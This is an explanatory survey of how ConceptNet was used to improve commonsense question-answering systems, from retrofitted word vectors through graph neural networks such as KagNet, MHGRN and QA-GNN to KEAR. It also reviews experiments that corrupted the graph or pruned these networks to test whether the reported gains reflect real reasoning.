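Word vectors, the lists of numbers behind the first CommonsenseQA baselines, usually come from text. Software learns them, for example, by predicting each word from the words around it, so words that appear in similar sentences end up with similar lists. Retrofitting, which Faruqui and colleagues published in 2015, adjusts finished vectors to agree with a knowledge graph. It looks for new vectors that stay close to the old ones and also close to their neighbours in the graph, by making this sum as small as possible:

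$$\Psi(Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\alpha_i \lVert q_i - \hat q_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{(i,j)\in E}\beta_{ij}\lVert q_i - q_j\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat q_i$ is the old vector of word $i$, $q_i$ is its new vector, and $E$ is the set of edges. The number $\alpha_i$ sets the penalty for moving a word away from its old vector, and $\beta_{ij}$ sets the penalty for leaving two linked words far apart. Speer and colleagues took $\beta_{ij}$ from the weights on ConceptNet's edges. If all the other vectors stay still, the best position for one word is a weighted average:

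$$q_i = \frac{\alpha_i \hat q_i + \sum_j \beta_{ij}\, q_j}{\alpha_i + \sum_j \beta_{ij}}$$

If all the weights are 1 and a word has two neighbours, its new vector is the average of its old vector and the two neighbours' vectors. The program repeats this over the whole vocabulary until the vectors settle.

Speer and colleagues also covered words that had no vector from text by setting $\alpha_i$ to zero, which leaves only the average of the neighbours. This gives the Czech word *studený* a vector near that of *cold* without any Czech text. Retrofitting also pulls all the vectors towards those of heavily connected words such as "person", so they subtracted the average of all the vectors at the end.

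The formula doesn't include the relation, so a UsedFor edge and an AtLocation edge of the same weight pull two words' vectors together equally. The vectors for "net" and "catching fish" end up close, but they don't record that a net is used for catching fish.

Speer and colleagues retrofitted two public sets of word vectors, word2vec (from 100 billion words of Google News) and GloVe (from 840 billion words of web pages), and merged the results into a set called ConceptNet Numberbatch. They tested it on 374 analogy questions of the kind that the SAT, the American college entrance exam, used to include, such as "fire is to hot as ice is to cold". Numberbatch answered 56.1% correctly, compared with 48.6% for word2vec and about 57.0% for the average college applicant. Its score tied a decade-old record set by Peter Turney's system LRA, which spent nine days searching the web for the words in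 the questions. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for Numberbatch runs from 51.0% to 61.2%, so its rank among the top systems could easily change with a different set.

Numberbatch's advantage disappeared on the Story Cloze Test, in which a program reads four sentences of a story and picks the sensible ending from two. Speer and colleagues averaged the vectors of the words and picked the ending closest to the rest of the story. Numberbatch got 59.4%, while LexVec, a set of vectors made only from text, got 59.9%. They concluded that any good set of vectors would get about 59% this way, because the method only measures whether an ending stays on the subject.

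On CommonsenseQA, Numberbatch beat GloVe without training (29.1% to 22.3%) but did worse in the trained models. Nobody seems to have explained the reversal. One plausible reason is that retrofitting pulls the question concept towards four of the five options, because all four are linked to it in ConceptNet. That would help a program reject the invented option, but it would also blur the differences a trained model needs to choose among the other four.

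### Story questions at SemEval 2018

SemEval is a yearly workshop where teams test their systems on unseen data. In 2018, its Task 11 gave programs a short story and simple questions about it, each with two options. About half of the answers were not in the story. The project's blog, ConceptNet (2018), repeats an example in which someone exercises at a gym and then spends about ten minutes in the sauna. The question of how long the person stayed can be answered from the story. Another question is "Where did they sit inside the sauna?", and the options are on the floor and on a bench. Answering it requires knowing that saunas have benches and that people usually prefer to sit on one.

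*Yuanfudao at SemEval-2018 Task 11* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that looked up such links directly. For each word in the story, it checked whether ConceptNet had an edge between that word and any word in the question or the answer. If so, it added to that word's input ten numbers representing the relation, choosing one relation at random when several matched. The rest of the input was a GloVe vector and simple facts about the word, such as its part of speech and how common it is. The system then compared the story, question and answer word by word to determine which parts of each mattered.

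Wang and colleagues removed one part at a time, a procedure known as an ablation, and measured the change on the 2,797 test questions:

| Version of the system | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 81.94% |
| Without earlier training on RACE, a large set of reading questions | 80.51% |
| Without ConceptNet relations | 81.08% |
| Without part-of-speech labels | 81.27% |
| Without word-frequency and word-overlap features | 81.35% |
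| Without labels for names | 81.87% |

ConceptNet raised the score by 0.86 points, or about 24 questions, only slightly more than part-of-speech labels did. Removing one of the three comparisons between story, question and answer raised the score to 82.20%, so changes of a few tenths of a point are probably noise.

This system came second in Wang and colleagues' own results, although the ConceptNet blog called it the top system. Their entry, which averaged nine trained copies of the model, got 83.95%, and a team called HFL got 84.13%, a difference of five questions. People got 98%.

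A year later, the graph's contribution looked even smaller. *Incorporating Relation Knowledge into Commonsense Reading Comprehension with Multi-task Learning* (2019) reports that the smaller version of BERT, with no graph, got 87.53% on Task 11. Training it on extra tasks about relations between words raised this to 88.23%. On the Story Cloze Test, the same plain model got 86.7%, compared with 59% for word vectors. Replacing the older reading system with BERT added 5.6 points on Task 11, while relation knowledge added less than one point to either system.

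The same workshop had a task on telling similar words apart, such as "cappuccino" and "espresso". ConceptNet's own entry, which used Numberbatch, came second with a score of 0.74, compared with 0.61 for a word2vec baseline. The winner, at 0.75, used a different graph called Probase. But a team listed as using no knowledge base scored 0.73, so the graph was useful for this task but not necessary.

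### One question, step by step

From 2019, the main line of work kept a language model for the text and added a graph neural network for ConceptNet. The first example in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is a CommonsenseQA question that asks where a child is likely to sit at a desk. The right answer is "schoolroom", and the wrong options include "office building" and "library".

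The program first matches words to concepts. In this question it finds *child*, *sit* and *desk*, and in the first option it finds *schoolroom*. This matching is crude. From "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?", a simple matcher also picks up *sort*, which is useless here, and *close*, which could mean near or shut.

Next the program retrieves a subgraph for each of the question's five answer options. Feng and colleagues take every concept that lies on a path of at most two edges between any two of the matched concepts, together with all the edges among them. For "schoolroom" this brings in *classroom*, which the question never mentions, because ConceptNet links *child* to *classroom* by AtLocation and *classroom* to *schoolroom* by Synonym.

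The systems from MHGRN onwards use a reduced version of ConceptNet with 799,273 nodes and about 2.5 million edges. They merge similar relations into 17 and add a reverse of each. Merging makes the graph denser but discards distinctions. For example, Synonym becomes RelatedTo. HasPrerequisite and HasLastSubevent both become HasSubevent, so the graph no longer records that sleep comes before a dream and cleaning the kitchen comes after cooking.

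A graph neural network then processes each subgraph. This is a neural network that computes a vector for every node by repeatedly combining the node's vector with those of its neighbours. One common version, which treats each relation differently, computes

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{r}\sum_{j\in \mathcal N_i^r} W_r\, h_j\Big)$$

where $h_j$ is the current vector of a neighbour, $\mathcal N_i^r$ is the set of neighbours that node $i$ has under relation $r$, and $N_i$ is the total number of neighbours. $W_r$ is a table of learned numbers, one table per relation, that changes the neighbour's vector before it arrives, and $\sigma$ is a simple fixed function. The changed vectors are called messages. In the first round, *classroom* receives a message from *child*. In the second, *schoolroom* receives a message from *classroom* that now carries some of the information from *child*.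 After two rounds, the vector for *schoolroom* depends on the fact that children are found in classrooms.

Finally, the program combines the node vectors into one vector $g$ for the subgraph. Meanwhile a language model has processed the question and the option together and produced a vector $s$. A small network takes both and outputs one number:

$$\text{score}(q,a) = \text{MLP}(s \oplus g)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means joining the two lists of numbers end to end, and MLP is an abbreviation for a small network of this kind. The program scores all five options and picks the one with the highest score. Other designs add a score from the graph to a score from the language model.

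Training adjusts both networks to raise the score of the right option relative to the others, without indicating which edges matter for each question. The graph network has to learn that from about 8,500 questions and their answers, and it can use any pattern in the subgraphs that correlates with right answers, whether or not the pattern is relevant to the question.

### Paths, messages and the question as a node

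Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *KagNet*, treated the subgraph as a collection of paths. For each pair of a question concept $i$ and an answer concept $j$, KagNet lists the paths of up to three edges between them. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time, turns each path into a vector. The vector for the pair is then a weighted sum over its paths:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k \hat\alpha_{ijk}\,\text{LSTM}(P_{ij}[k])$$

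$P_{ij}[k]$ is the $k$-th path. The network computes its attention weight, $\hat\alpha_{ijk}$, which is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the path counts. The weights for one pair add up to 1. Another set of attention weights combines the pairs into a vector for the whole subgraph.

Many paths are implausible, so Lin and colleagues scored each triple for plausibility, multiplied the scores along each path, and removed the paths that fell below a threshold, about a third of the total. On a set of 1,241 test questions, BERT-large alone got 55.84%. Adding KagNet raised this to 57.16% with the weak paths removed but lowered it to 55.27% with all the paths kept.

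Listing paths is also expensive, because their number grows exponentially with length. MHGRN, the system that Feng and colleagues built, avoids the list by sending messages along several edges at once. The message that node $i$ receives over paths of $k$ edges is, with some scaling terms left out,

$$z_i^k = \sum_{(j,r_1,\dots,r_k,i)} \frac{\alpha(j,r_1,\dots,r_k,i)}{d_i^k}\; W^k_{r_k}\cdots W^1_{r_1}\,x_j$$

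Here $x_j$ is the vector of the concept where the path starts, each $W$ stands for one relation on the path, $\alpha$ is the path's attention weight, and $d_i^k$ is the sum of those weights. In the desk question, *schoolroom* receives $W^2_{\text{RelatedTo}}\,W^1_{\text{AtLocation}}\,x_{\text{child}}$ in a single step.

The attention weight depends partly on which relation follows which, so the network can learn that AtLocation followed by CapableOf rarely makes sense. If a dog is in a kennel and a kennel can hold five animals, we learn little about the dog. Because the weight breaks down into such pairs, the program can add up all the paths without listing them, and computing time grows only in proportion to path length. Accuracy on the validation questions rose up to paths of three edges and fell at four. Feng and colleagues suggest that longer paths bring in too much noise.

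Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, went after the irrelevant concepts directly. Subgraphs contain a lot of them. One of their examples includes "holiday" and "river bank", which have nothing to do with the question, and "human" and "place", which are too general to help. QA-GNN puts each concept's name next to the question and option and has a language model compute how probable the name is in that context:

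$$\rho_v = f_{\text{head}}\big(f_{\text{enc}}([\text{text}(z);\,\text{text}(v)])\big)$$

The text $z$ is the question with one option, $v$ is the concept, and the two functions are the parts of the language model that process the text and output a probability. The program keeps the 200 highest-scoring concepts and also gives the scores to the graph network.

QA-GNN's other idea was to make the question itself a node. The program adds a node for $z$, starts it with the language model's vector, and connects it to every concept that the question or the option mentions. Each round then updates all the nodes, including this one:

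$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = f_n\Big(\sum_{s\in \mathcal N_t\cup\{t\}} \alpha_{st}\, m_{st}\Big) + h_t^{(\ell)}$$

The message $m_{st}$ depends on the relation and on the types of the two nodes (question text, question concept, answer concept or other). The attention weight $\alpha_{st}$ also depends on the relevance scores, and $f_n$ is a small network. Over five rounds, information can pass from the question's text into the graph and back. Removing the connections between the question node and the concepts lowered accuracy on the validation questions from 76.54% to 74.81%, and removing the relevance scores lowered it to 75.56%.

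In QA-GNN the language model has finished with the text before the graph network starts, and it passes on only one vector. Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), in *GreaseLM*, let the two networks exchange information in several layers. They added one special token to the text and one special node to the graph. After each of the later layers, a small network mixes the two:

$$[h_{\text{int}};\,e_{\text{int}}] = \text{MInt}\big([\tilde h_{\text{int}};\,\tilde e_{\text{int}}]\big)$$

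The vectors $\tilde h_{\text{int}}$ and $\tilde e_{\text{int}}$ represent the special token and the special node before the exchange, and the left side gives their new values. In the next layer, the token can influence every word and the node can influence every linked concept. Information from the graph therefore reaches the words while the language model is still processing them.

### Scores

All four systems have scores on the in-house split of CommonsenseQA, for which Lin and colleagues randomly chose 1,241 training questions as a test set. The language model in every row but the last is RoBERTa-large, an improved relative of BERT with about 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The graph gain is the system's score minus the score of RoBERTa-large alone.

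| System | How it uses the graph | In-house test | Graph gain | Official test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large alone | Not at all | 68.69% | | 72.1% |
| KagNet | Paths between concepts | 69.01% | 0.3 | |
| MHGRN | Messages over several edges | 71.11% | 2.4 | 75.4% |
| QA-GNN | Question as a node, relevance scores | 73.41% | 4.7 | 76.1% |
| GreaseLM | Exchange between text and graph layers | 74.2% | 5.5 | |
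| UnifiedQA, 11 billion parameters | Not at all | | | 79.1% |

The in-house scores are averages over several training runs, and individual runs typically differ from the average by half a point to a point. KagNet's gain is too small to distinguish from zero. The later gains are larger than this variation, but GreaseLM's 0.8-point lead over QA-GNN is about as large as QA-GNN's variation between runs.

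When Lin and colleagues added KagNet to RoBERTa, accuracy on the 1,221 validation questions rose from 77.47% to 77.56%, a difference of one question. MHGRN improved on BERT-large by 5.2 points and on RoBERTa-large by 2.4. The graph generally added less to stronger language models, although MHGRN's gain over BERT-base was 3.8 points, smaller than its gain over BERT-large.

UnifiedQA is a text-only model about 30 times the size of the others and was trained on more data. The official test differs from the in-house one, so only the last column allows a direct comparison. In that column, UnifiedQA beats QA-GNN by three points, or about 34 of 1,140 questions. Feng and colleagues decline to compare their system with UnifiedQA because it costs so much more to train. That is reasonable if the aim is a good small system, but anyone with enough computing power could get the same improvement without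 ConceptNet.

The baseline was also probably weaker than it could have been. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA*, got 76.7% from plain RoBERTa-large on the validation questions, which are the same in both splits. In the in-house experiments, plain RoBERTa-large got 73.07% on them and QA-GNN got 76.54%. The comparison is not quite fair, because Xu and colleagues report the best of three runs and could train on about 1,200 more questions. Still, the difference between the two RoBERTa-large scores is about as large as QA-GNN's gain on those questions.

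*GNN Is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) matched the performance of these systems with a network that does little more than count edges, so it is also unclear how much of the gain requires their complexity.

MHGRN, QA-GNN and GreaseLM were also tested on OpenBookQA, a set of 5,957 elementary science questions with four options each. The questions were not built from ConceptNet's triples. Answering one usually takes a fact from the accompanying "open book" of science facts plus some everyday knowledge. For example, "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?" has the options a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon in a cafeteria, cotton candy at a store and a cotton hat. Choosing the spoon takes the fact that metal conducts heat and the everyday knowledge that a steel spoon is metal.

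On OpenBookQA's 500 test questions, RoBERTa-large alone got 64.8% and QA-GNN got 67.8%, but the runs varied by more than two points either way. The differences were clearer when the language model also received relevant facts from the open book as text. It then got 78.4% alone, 80.6% with MHGRN, 82.8% with QA-GNN and 84.8% with GreaseLM. The book's facts raised the language model's score by 13.6 points, and the best of these graph networks added another 6.4. UnifiedQA scored higher than all of them, at 87.2%.

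### Questions with "not"

Negation is a good test of whether a graph helps a system reason. ConceptNet has few negative facts, and the matching step ignores words like "not", so the system retrieves the same subgraph for a question and its opposite. Lin and colleagues listed this among KagNet's failures, since it can lead the model to pick exactly the wrong answer.

Yasunaga and colleagues measured it by picking out the test questions that contain words such as "no", "not" or "unlikely".

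| System | All in-house test questions | Questions with negation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large alone | 68.7% | 54.2% |
| KagNet | 69.0% | 54.2% |
| MHGRN | 71.1% | 54.8% |
| QA-GNN without links from the question node to the graph | 71.5% | 55.1% |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% | 58.8% |

QA-GNN scored 4.6 points higher than RoBERTa alone on negated questions and 4.7 points higher on all questions, so its gain was not specific to negation. Its accuracy on negated questions was still nearly 15 points below its overall accuracy, the same gap that RoBERTa had alone. The QA-GNN paper took the gain on negated questions as evidence of strength in structured reasoning, since earlier systems had gained almost nothing on them. The results do suggest that linking the question to the graph matters for these questions.

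The sample is also small. Zhang and colleagues counted 83 questions with negation among the 1,221 validation questions. RoBERTa got 63.8% of them right, QA-GNN 66.2% and GreaseLM 69.9%, which works out to 53, 55 and 58 questions. If the test set has a similar share of negation questions, QA-GNN's 4.6 points amount to about four questions.

Yasunaga and colleagues also rewrote a few questions by hand to see how the predictions changed. One question asks what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair. RoBERTa chose "hair brush", and QA-GNN correctly chose "art supply". When the "not" was removed, QA-GNN correctly switched to "hair brush". Another question asks whether a person who has to read a very dry book may become interested or bored. RoBERTa chose "bored" in every version. QA-GNN chose "bored" for the original and switched to "interested" when a single "not" reversed the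 meaning.

QA-GNN also chose "interested" when the question had two negations, asking what a reader may not become if a book is not dry, where the answer is "bored". Yasunaga and colleagues leave double negation to future work. The answers to the book question match those of a program that switches its answer whenever a question contains "not", however many times the word appears. Three changed versions of one question cannot settle whether QA-GNN works this way, but they give no reason to think that it works out what the negation applies to.

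### Triples as text

A simpler way to use the graph is to write a triple out in words and add it to the language model's input. When Lin and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a small network that had no previous training on general text, accuracy on the in-house test fell from 32.12% to 31.02%. KagNet raised the same network's accuracy to 34.57%. A language model already trained on large amounts of text can make better use of an added sentence.

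KEAR, the system in Xu and colleagues' paper, relied on this. Its name stands for "knowledgeable external attention for commonsense reasoning", but the method is mostly retrieval. For each option, KEAR collects three kinds of text:

- **One triple from ConceptNet.** If an edge runs from the question concept to the option, KEAR takes it. Otherwise it looks at the triples that start from the option and takes the one with the highest score. The score is the edge's weight multiplied by $N/N_r$, where $N$ is the number of these triples and $N_r$ is the number that share its relation, so rarer relations score higher.
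- **Two definitions from Wiktionary**, one for the question concept and one for the option.
- **Up to ten similar training questions with their right answers.** A standard search method finds these by matching words, including the words of the triples and definitions.

KEAR joins all this to the question and the option and passes it to a fine-tuned language model, which scores each option as usual. The model's design doesn't need to change.

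Xu and colleagues tested each kind of text separately on the 1,221 validation questions. With DeBERTaV3-large, a Microsoft language model of 418 million parameters, the results were:

| Text added to the question and option | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | |
| ConceptNet triple | 86.7% | 2.1 |
| Wiktionary definitions | 85.1% | 0.5 |
| Similar training questions | 87.1% | 2.5 |
| All three | 91.2% | 6.6 |

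ConceptNet contributed 2.1 points on its own, or about 26 questions. With two other language models it added 2.6 and 3.1 points. The score for each setting is the best of three runs, so all the scores are a little too high. The choice of language model mattered more than the graph. Moving from RoBERTa-large to DeBERTaV3-large, which is only slightly larger, raised the score by 7.9 points with no added text.

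Even the 2.1 points may not reflect useful knowledge. CommonsenseQA's files name the question concept, and KEAR uses that label to look for a direct edge to each answer option. The invented option often has none, so KEAR falls back on a triple linking that option to some other concept, and the added text can then reveal which option was invented. By the rough formula given earlier, this leak could add 3.4 points to a system that starts at 84.6%, which is more than the whole gain. Nobody has shown that KEAR used the triples this way, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

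The gain from similar training questions raises the same kind of doubt. A search for questions about rivers and waterfalls is likely to find other river questions from the same set of three, and their answers would let a program eliminate options. Xu and colleagues got nearly all of the benefit from CommonsenseQA alone, which fits this explanation. Searching only its training questions gave 87.0%, and searching a pool of 17 datasets gave 87.1%.

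KEAR became known for scoring 89.4% on the official test, where people scored 88.9%. The score came from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of separately trained models. On the validation questions the ensemble scored 93.4%, 2.2 points more than the best single model in the table. The four-point drop from validation to test probably came partly from choosing settings and runs by their validation scores.

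KEAR's lead over people is half a point, or about six of the 1,140 test questions, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the human figure. If removing ConceptNet lowered the ensemble's test score by about as much as it lowered the single model's validation score, KEAR would have scored around 87% without the graph, just under the human figure.

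## Experiments that altered or simplified the graph, 2020 to 2022

The papers introducing KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN attributed their gains to reasoning, in which the graph network follows a chain of linked concepts, such as child, classroom and schoolroom, and estimates whether the facts along it support an answer option. A higher score can't confirm this explanation, because the extra network might also help by picking up which options have many edges in the graph, or because training it changes the language model. From 2020, some researchers corrupted ConceptNet to see whether accuracy fell, and others removed parts of the graph network to see how little of it was needed for the same score.

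### Corrupting the graph under a frozen system

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020), Raman, Agarwal and colleagues trained two systems on the real ConceptNet and then fixed their weights. They corrupted every edge in the graph and ran the same test questions again, because a system that relies on facts should do worse when the facts become nonsense. The two systems were MHGRN and a Relation Network (RN), a simpler design that combines the paths between question and answer concepts. Both used BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, to process the text.

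The team had four simple ways to corrupt an edge such as (child, AtLocation, classroom):

- Relation swapping exchanges the labels of two random edges. If the other edge is (knife, CapableOf, cut), the results are (child, CapableOf, classroom) and (knife, AtLocation, cut).
- Relation replacement puts in the least plausible relation available, perhaps (child, MadeOf, classroom).
- Edge rewiring keeps *child* and AtLocation but attaches them to a concept that is not one of *child*'s neighbours.
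- Edge deletion removes the edge. The team stopped when ten edges were left in the whole graph.

The plausibility figures come from a separate scoring function, $s_G$, which the team trained on ConceptNet to estimate how likely a triple is to be in it. The average over all the triples $T'$ of a corrupted graph $G'$ measures how much of the original meaning is left:

$$\text{ATS}(G') = \frac{1}{|T'|}\sum_{(e_1,r,e_2)\in T'} s_G(e_1,r,e_2)$$

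The original graph scores 0.940, and replacing its relations lowers the score to 0.329. Swapping relations lowers it only to 0.831, probably because many swaps exchange one RelatedTo for another and change nothing. Deleting edges leaves it at 0.933, because the score is averaged over only the remaining edges.

They also trained a program, called a policy, to corrupt the graph so that its meaning moved as far as possible from the original while the frozen system's accuracy stayed high. The policy starts from a random concept, picks one of its edges, and replaces the edge's relation with one of the least plausible alternatives. At least once every few hundred changes, it receives a reward based on how well the frozen system answers questions, and it learns which implausible changes reduce accuracy the least. A second version rewires edges instead of replacing their relations.

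| Graph given to the system | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.41% | 53.41% | 62.00% | 62.00% |
| Real ConceptNet | 56.87% | 57.21% | 66.80% | 68.00% |
| Relations swapped | 53.42% | 53.42% | 67.00% | 67.30% |
| Relations replaced | 53.42% | 52.22% | 66.80% | 67.60% |
| Edges rewired | 53.42% | 52.22% | 66.60% | 67.00% |
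| All but ten edges deleted | 52.21% | 51.00% | 66.80% | 67.60% |
| Edges rewired by the policy | 54.89% | 55.05% | 67.00% | 67.80% |
| Relations replaced by the policy | 55.21% | 55.52% | 67.30% | 67.70% |

### CommonsenseQA: the simple corruptions erased the gain

On CommonsenseQA, the real graph raised accuracy by 3.5 points for RN and 3.8 for MHGRN, or about 43 and 47 of the 1,241 in-house test questions. All four simple corruptions eliminated this gain. Relation swapping is the most informative because it leaves every connection in place, yet it returned both systems to their scores without a graph, so the frozen networks depended on the relation labels.

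This doesn't show that they treated the labels as facts. A frozen network can also fail because scrambled input looks unlike anything in its training. The figures also need some caution. Four of the eight scores for simple corruption are exactly 53.42%, although the workshop version of the paper by Raman and colleagues describes the results as averages of three runs. Different corruptions of different networks should rarely agree to a hundredth of a point.

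The policy did better than random corruption. With its best graphs, RN kept 1.8 points of its 3.5-point gain and MHGRN kept 2.1 of its 3.8, a little over half. Those graphs scored as low on plausibility as the ones made by plain relation replacement. The paper's abstract describes "little to no drop in performance", which fits OpenBookQA but not these results.

The workshop version also suggests that a corrupted graph sometimes beats the real one because changing relations may correct some of ConceptNet's wrong labels. That seems unlikely when the method picks the least plausible relations. The largest such improvement in the table, from 66.80% to 67.30%, amounts to two or three questions out of 500, so chance is a better explanation.

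### OpenBookQA: ten edges were enough

On OpenBookQA the graph appeared to help more, adding 4.8 points for RN and 6.0 for MHGRN, and no corruption of the graph removed the gain. With only ten edges left in ConceptNet, RN scored the same and MHGRN lost 0.4 points, or two questions, so the gains did not come from following edges.

In a further experiment, the team replaced the graph network's entire output with zeros, so the graph could provide no information about the question. RN still scored 64.80% and MHGRN 66.40%, so both kept more than half of the gain. On CommonsenseQA, the same change lowered the scores to about 53% and 54%, close to the score without a graph.

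The OpenBookQA result has two possible explanations that don't involve everyday knowledge. Training with a graph network attached may have improved the language model itself, or the text-only score of 62.00% may have been low by chance, since scores on 500 questions easily move by a couple of points from one training run to the next. The paper doesn't report whether the team retrained the systems for the test with zeros, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

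Even with edges deleted, the program still matches the words of the question and the option to concepts, and each concept still has its vector. This may explain the difference of a few points between the zero-output scores and the scores with ten edges.

### Whether the policy had the answers

The reward for question answering measures how closely the frozen system's predicted probabilities match the true answers, so the policy learned from the answers to some set of questions. If these were the test questions, its result means much less, because the policy could have put hints into the graph. For example, it could have relabelled an edge next to a correct option with a relation that raises the frozen network's score for that option.

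Neither version of the paper says which data was used to compute the reward for question answering. For the film and music recommendation experiments, both say the reward was accuracy on development data. For question answering, the general definition of the goal uses accuracy on the test set. If the team followed that definition literally, information about the test answers could have leaked into the altered graph, which is worrying. Each reward would have revealed little, since the policy gets one number for up to hundreds of changes, but the policy changed the whole graph, which leaves a lot of room for such information to accumulate. The team released its code, so someone could check.

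Even with a clean reward, the policy's success would be limited evidence of how the systems use the real graph, because the policy searches for nonsense that produces the same response in one particular network. People can also construct noisy images that a classifier labels "dog", but this doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the features of real dogs. The simple corruptions are a fairer test of how the systems used the real graph, and on CommonsenseQA their results are evidence that the graph helped.

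*SalKG* (2021) includes a similar test on CommonsenseQA, shuffling either all the relation labels or all the concept labels. One variant of its system, paired with RN and either BERT or RoBERTa, lost less than one point when the relations were shuffled. That variant can ignore the graph for any given question and may have done so once the labels were shuffled, so its small loss is weaker support for Raman and colleagues than it appears. A variant that relies more heavily on individual parts of the graph lost more.

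### What people thought of the explanations

Designers of graph networks often present the path with the highest attention weight as the reason for an answer. To test such paths, Raman and colleagues took from each test set ten questions that MHGRN had answered correctly, and showed five raters the top path for every answer option. The raters judged each path's readability (whether its facts were understandable) and usefulness (whether it helped to predict the right answer).

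| Paths from | CommonsenseQA, readable | CommonsenseQA, useful | OpenBookQA, readable | OpenBookQA, useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ConceptNet | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.232 |
| Relations replaced by the policy | 0.452 | 0.268 | 0.418 | 0.156 |
| Edges rewired by the policy | 0.429 | 0.285 | 0.410 | 0.179 |

Readability is scored from 0 to 1. The usefulness scale is 0, 1 or 2 in the paper but 0 to 1 in the slides for the conference talk. The raters found the real graph's paths only moderately readable and, on either scale, not very useful. Their agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

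The low usefulness scores also result from the way the paths were rated. Raters saw one path per answer option, so four out of five CommonsenseQA paths led to a wrong answer, and even a good system's path to a wrong answer may not help anyone find the right one.

The workshop version reports a different study, with three raters and 30 questions, in which the raters agreed even less (a kappa of 0.19). For the real graph on CommonsenseQA, its table gives 0.081 out of 1 for readability and 0.720 out of 2 for usability, or 36% of the maximum. The two columns may be swapped, since it seems unlikely that raters would find paths nearly unreadable and still fairly useful. The policy's paths scored almost the same as the real ones on CommonsenseQA (0.115 and 0.706).

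Both versions then report correlations of 0.845, 0.932 and 0.932 between the measures of corruption and the human ratings. Two studies with different raters and different scores would not produce the same three numbers, so the final paper probably carried them over from the earlier version.

In the slides, Raman and colleagues conclude that these systems do not use the graph "in a way that makes sense to humans". Their chart shows results from OpenBookQA, where MHGRN lost 0.3 points with the policy's relations, but on CommonsenseQA it lost 1.7. The ratings do support the conclusion about explanations. A developer who shows users the highest-weighted path will often show them something that doesn't explain the answer.

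### Pruning the graph network

In *GNN Is a Counter?*, Wang and colleagues simplified the graph neural networks rather than ConceptNet, using a pruning method called SparseVD. SparseVD treats each adjustable number in a network as a range of values, adds random noise to it during training, and applies a penalty that favours noise over precision. Numbers the network can do without end up as pure noise, and the method sets them to zero. The share of numbers that remains in each part of the network indicates how much that part contributes.

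Pruning did not reduce accuracy. On the in-house test, KagNet went from 69.01% to 70.48%, MHGRN from 71.11% to 72.66%, and QA-GNN from 73.41% to 73.57%. In all three systems, pruning removed nearly all of the layers that take in the concept vectors, so the networks made little use of the numbers that distinguish *classroom* from *river*. QA-GNN also did not need its relevance scores as an input to the network, though the system had still used them to choose which concepts to retrieve.

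QA-GNN's edge encoder was the part that was hard to prune. It takes as input the relation on each edge and the roles of the two concepts, such as question concept or answer concept. This agrees with the relation-swapping result on CommonsenseQA, which showed that the relation labels carried a signal.

Wang and colleagues then built a network, Graph Soft Counter, out of what was left. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, the soft count, which depends only on the start concept's role, the relation and the end concept's role. Each concept has a number that starts at zero. In each of two rounds, every edge adds the number of the concept it comes from to its own, and each concept's number then becomes the sum of the numbers on its incoming edges. The final number at the question's node is the graph score, which the system adds to the language model's score for that option.

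The best version keeps only the concepts that the question and the option mention, all of which have links to the question node. In that case the two rounds reduce to a single sum:

$$S_{\text{graph}} = \sum_t c_t\, n_t$$

where $n_t$ is the number of edges of type $t$ and $c_t$ is their soft count. The graph score is literally a weighted count of edges.

Wang and colleagues report that this network has about 3,000 parameters, compared with 2.8 million for QA-GNN's graph network. With RoBERTa-large, it scored 74.48% on the in-house test, 1.1 points above QA-GNN and slightly above GreaseLM's 74.2%. It trained in about two hours, while QA-GNN took more than ten. On the official test it scored 76.2% and QA-GNN scored 76.1%, a difference of one question.

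An even simpler baseline used no message passing. It counted how often each type of edge occurs and passed the counts to a small ordinary neural network, which scored 73.62% from direct edges and 74.13% when it also counted two-edge combinations. The soft counter's accuracy fell as more of the graph was retrieved, from 74.40% with up to 32 concepts per option to 73.93% with 64 and 72.78% with 128. Retrieving bridging concepts such as *classroom*, which the desk question never mentions, therefore did not improve accuracy.

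A one-point gap between these systems means little. Two training runs of the same counter had a "correct overlap" of 69%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of noisy data. This is probably the share of all test questions that both runs answered correctly, because even two unrelated systems with 74.5% accuracy would share more than 69% of their right answers. If so, each run got about 68 questions right that the other got wrong, five times the 13-question gap between the counter and QA-GNN.

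They also found that QA-GNN's published OpenBookQA score of 70.53% came from choosing the best version of each run by its accuracy on the test questions. Choosing by accuracy on the validation questions, as the rules require, gives 67.80%. The difference of 2.7 points is about as large as many of the gains in this field.

### Counting edges for two options

Suppose the question is "Which pet likes milk?" and two of the options are "cat" and "bowl". The matched question concepts are *pet* and *milk*. Suppose also that ConceptNet has three relevant edges: (cat, IsA, pet), (cat, Desires, milk) and (milk, AtLocation, bowl). The system stores every edge in both directions.

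Wang and colleagues list the 30 highest soft counts in a trained counter, the smallest of which is 0.04. An IsA edge from an answer concept to a question concept counts 0.31, a Desires edge in the same direction counts 0.22, and the reverse of the Desires edge counts 0.13. The reverse of the IsA edge is not listed, so it counts less than 0.04, and "cat" gets between 0.66 and 0.70 in total. The list has no AtLocation edge between a question concept and an answer concept, so "bowl" gets less than 0.08 in total for its edge and the reverse.

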